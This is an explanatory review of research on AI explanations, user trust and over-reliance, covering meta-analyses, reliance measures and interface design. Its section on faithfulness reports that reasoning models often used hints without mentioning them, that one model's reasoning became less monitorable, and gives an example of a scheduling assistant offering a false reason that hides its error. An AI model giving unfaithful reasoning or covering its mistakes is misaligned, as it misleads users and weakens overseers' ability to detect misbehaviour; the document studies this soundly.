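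Most experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show how trust changes as people get used to a system. *Trust Development and Explainability* followed users of PLANT, a study assistant, for seven days. PLANT recommended ways to prepare for quizzes, such as reading bullet points or listening to a summary. The researchers simulated its personalised advice. Some participants received only correct recommendations, while others received a faulty one. In each group, some participants could open a short description of how PLANT made its recommendations.

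Participants treated the faulty recommendation as a breach of trust. They also showed a trend toward finding PLANT more trustworthy when explanations were available, even if they didn't open them. A trend is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible, because a company that offers to explain itself seems to have nothing to hide, even if few customers check. An unread explanation can't help anyone predict the system, so any rise in stated trust isn't based on new evidence about how the system behaves.

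Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives people what they need to decide for themselves. Better information will sometimes lower trust. A developer who measures success only by higher trust scores will therefore count an explanation that correctly warns users about a fault as a failure.

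### Predicting the system and predicting its mistakes

A good explanation should help users predict what a system will do, but being able to predict a system doesn't always help them decide when to rely on it. Suppose a user learns that a classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, gives great weight to the word "delicious". She can now predict that it will label "the delicious smell was the only good thing about this beer" as positive. To see that this label is wrong, she also has to notice that the review is negative. If she can't judge reviews herself, she will predict the classifier's answers correctly but still accept its mistakes.

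Bansal and colleagues warn that researchers can reach misleading conclusions if they test explanations by asking people to guess a model's output instead of measuring the decisions people make with its help. The warning is fair when the AI only gives advice, but being able to predict the output is more useful in itself when a robot acts on its own. An operator who knows that the robot is about to turn left can move out of the way, even if turning left is a mistake.

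Reviews of whether explanations improve decisions may therefore provide little evidence about whether they help people predict a model's output. Haag (2026) excluded 15 reports from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* because participants had to predict a model's output rather than make a decision themselves. This made the remaining studies easier to compare, but it also means a small average effect on decisions doesn't rule out a larger effect on prediction.

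### Why studies disagree

Haag combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people's decisions were either correct or incorrect. Compared with no AI, an AI that explained its advice improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Compared with the same sort of AI without explanations, the improvement was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. In Bansal's beer task, where scores had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point, or one more correct answer in every 200 reviews.

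Even this may be an overstatement. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, partly by checking whether the researchers had randomly assigned participants to groups.

| Risk of bias | Improvement from adding explanations, in standard deviations |
|---|---:|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The least reliable studies found the largest benefits. When Haag left out studies with a high risk of bias, the average benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

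Studies also differ in what they compare explanations with. A company that introduces an AI and explanations at the same time may find that its users decide better, but nearly all of the improvement may come from the recommendations. A study that compares explanations with recommendations alone may find a benefit that would disappear if the comparison group had seen the AI's confidence. Haag had to combine studies with and without confidence scores into one comparison group.

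Haag found no significant differences between types of explanation that would account for the conflicting results. Explanations that showed which inputs mattered improved performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and similar examples improved it by 0.07. Counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the answer, lowered it by 0.02. However, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which similar examples improved people's overall performance and highlighted inputs did not, both on a dataset of tables and on one of text. Haag's confidence interval for examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so they could still have a useful effect in some tasks. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type. A similar past case might help someone judge a loan application but be of little use for checking a logical argument.

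Researchers also measure over-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, about half of which used a newer approach that compares people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. The two answers can be compared in an example where an AI gives 20 wrong recommendations. Before seeing them, a user had reached the same wrong answer as the AI in 12 cases and the right answer in 8. If she keeps her answer in the 12 and switches to the AI's answer in 4 of the 8, her final answer matches the AI's in 16 cases, but she changed it after seeing the advice in only 4.

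A user who accepts 16 of an AI's 20 wrong recommendations has an over-reliance rate of 80% by the older measure. The newer measure excludes the 12 cases where she and the AI agreed from the start. In the other 8, she began with the right answer and kept it 4 times, which gives a score of 50%. If an explanation stopped two of her four switches to a wrong answer, the older measure would fall from 80% to 70% and the newer one would rise from 50% to 75%. Two research teams using different measures could therefore disagree about how much the explanation helped the same people.

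The newer measure is better for judging an explanation's effect on reliance, because it separates mistakes the AI caused from those the user would have made anyway. But it requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which may make them think harder than they would at work.

Effort and stakes also matter. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a correct answer matters to them, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional e-mail, than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. Yet 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that non-experts are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. Professionals might therefore benefit more from explanations than these participants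 did, but only studies with professionals could establish this.

Overall, the evidence suggests that explanations slightly raise the trust users say they have, but it does not support them as a general remedy for over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list more promising results for second opinions and for "cognitive forcing", designing the interface so that users have to think about the problem, for instance by answering before they see the AI's advice.

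### Faithful and unfaithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds convincing. Users can easily confuse the two because they usually see only the explanation, not the process behind it.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, researchers prepared the expert explanations, while a separate model made the AI's recommendations. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase in support of each answer. For the logic questions, a researcher condensed a textbook's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments for the wrong ones. This was a sensible way to test whether better explanations would help, but it meant that the explanations didn't report why the model had made its recommendations. Participants still tended to rate the AI's help more highly when they saw the explanations.

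An unfaithful explanation can therefore raise operational trust without being evidence that the system met its specification. Suppose the scheduling assistant misreads a colleague's calendar, misses a free slot at 10 a.m. and books a meeting for 2 p.m. When the user asks why, it replies that 2 p.m. was the earliest time that suited everyone. The explanation satisfies her, but it hides the fact that the assistant broke its specification.

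Unfaithful explanations can help users make correct predictions for a while. A robot might say it avoids gravel because its wheels slip, when in fact its camera mistakes pale surfaces for water. As long as all the gravel is pale, its operator will predict its route correctly. The predictions will fail when the robot drives onto dark gravel or avoids a pale concrete floor. To catch such errors, a tester has to include cases where the stated reason and other possible reasons would lead to different behaviour.

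The problem is more serious with language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin showing that this written reasoning may not give the actual reasons for the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models' stated reasoning faithfully reflects what influences their answers. The researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. The models often used hints without mentioning them.

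This method can detect an important omission without anyone having to understand the model's internal workings. But a model that mentions the hint may still leave out something else, so passing the test doesn't show that its reasoning is faithful in general. A model can also change its answer by chance, so researchers have to check how often it switches without a hint.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning harder to use for detecting misbehaviour.

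A user can benefit from a model's reasoning even if it isn't faithful. If the model writes out a proof, she can check each step, and a valid proof is valid however the model found it. But if she asks why the model deleted a file, she has no proof to check and needs to know what happened.

### What explanations are still good for

The studies of joint accuracy leave out several good reasons to explain a system's behaviour, such as exposing faults. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her co-authors, who argue that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust but "allow users to discern whether to trust them". *AI Knows Best?* cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question its decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

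A fault that one person notices can matter to many others. Suppose 1,000 users read a classifier's explanations, and one of them sees that the system is classifying X-rays by a hospital's label in the corner of the image. If she reports this and the developer fixes it, everyone benefits. An experiment that measured the users' average accuracy before the fix would find that the explanations had almost no effect.

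Explanations also let people contest decisions. A loan applicant who learns that the bank's system recorded her income as £12,000 instead of £21,000 can ask the bank to correct it. The bank has already relied on the system, so the explanation is useful to her even if she trusts the system less afterwards. But it has to reflect how the system actually reached its decision. If the explanation were plausible but false, she might spend months correcting something that hadn't affected the decision.

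Finally, an explanation can correct a mistaken expectation. The passengers in the swerving car needed only to hear about the collision ahead. They had no recommendation to accept or reject, so a study of reliance wouldn't measure this benefit either.

These are strong reasons to provide explanations, but they apply only if somebody reads the explanation, notices the problem and can act on it. If a bank explains its decisions but offers no way to appeal, its customers learn the reasons but can do little to change the decision.

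### Rules for designing explanations

Tate argues that the explanation that best helps an operator rely on a system appropriately will generally not be the one that best supports a regulator's decision. For example, a drone might report to an inspector that it turned back because its battery had fallen below the required 30%. Its operator may benefit more from learning that it will probably turn back ten minutes early on cold days. A log can confirm the first explanation, but the second is a forecast that may be wrong, so designers should make the interface clearly distinguish reports of the rule a system applied from predictions of what it will do.

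Explanations should also link to logged evidence, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it has no connection to the system's actual decision. If the scheduling assistant reports that a colleague was busy at 10 a.m., the user should be able to open the calendar entry it read. In the case of the misread calendar, the user would have found the slot empty. If the software has no record of the reason, it should indicate this and report only what it did.

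Stating uncertainty is worthwhile too. Bansal and colleagues divided each set of 50 reviews into two halves by the AI's confidence, and the results were the same for beer and books:

| AI's confidence | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Higher half | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Lower half | 18 | 7 | 25 |

A user who checked only the lower-confidence half would have examined seven of the AI's eight mistakes. But the researchers first had to correct the AI's confidence scores, because the original scores were a poor guide to how often it was right. Raees and Papangelis also report that showing an AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. Printing a percentage is probably not enough to make users act on it. An interface could instead ask the user for her own answer before it shows a low-confidence recommendation, which would combine the AI's uncertainty with cognitive forcing.

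When a system's behaviour changes, it should tell its users before they have to ask. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, finds that explanations are most needed at the beginning of an interaction and when something unexpected happens. An update can create both situations at once, because the user is in effect starting again with a new system without knowing it. A delivery robot that has learned to leave parcels at the back gate should tell the customer before the first delivery there, and let them refuse.

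Developers should test whether an explanation helps users predict what the system will do, not only whether they like it. They could show one group 50 past cases with explanations and another group the same cases without them. Both groups would then predict the system's answers in new cases, without seeing explanations, since a highlighted phrase might reveal the answer. The new cases should include rare ones and some where the system is wrong. Participants should also say whether they would accept the system's answer, because people can predict an answer without noticing that it is wrong.
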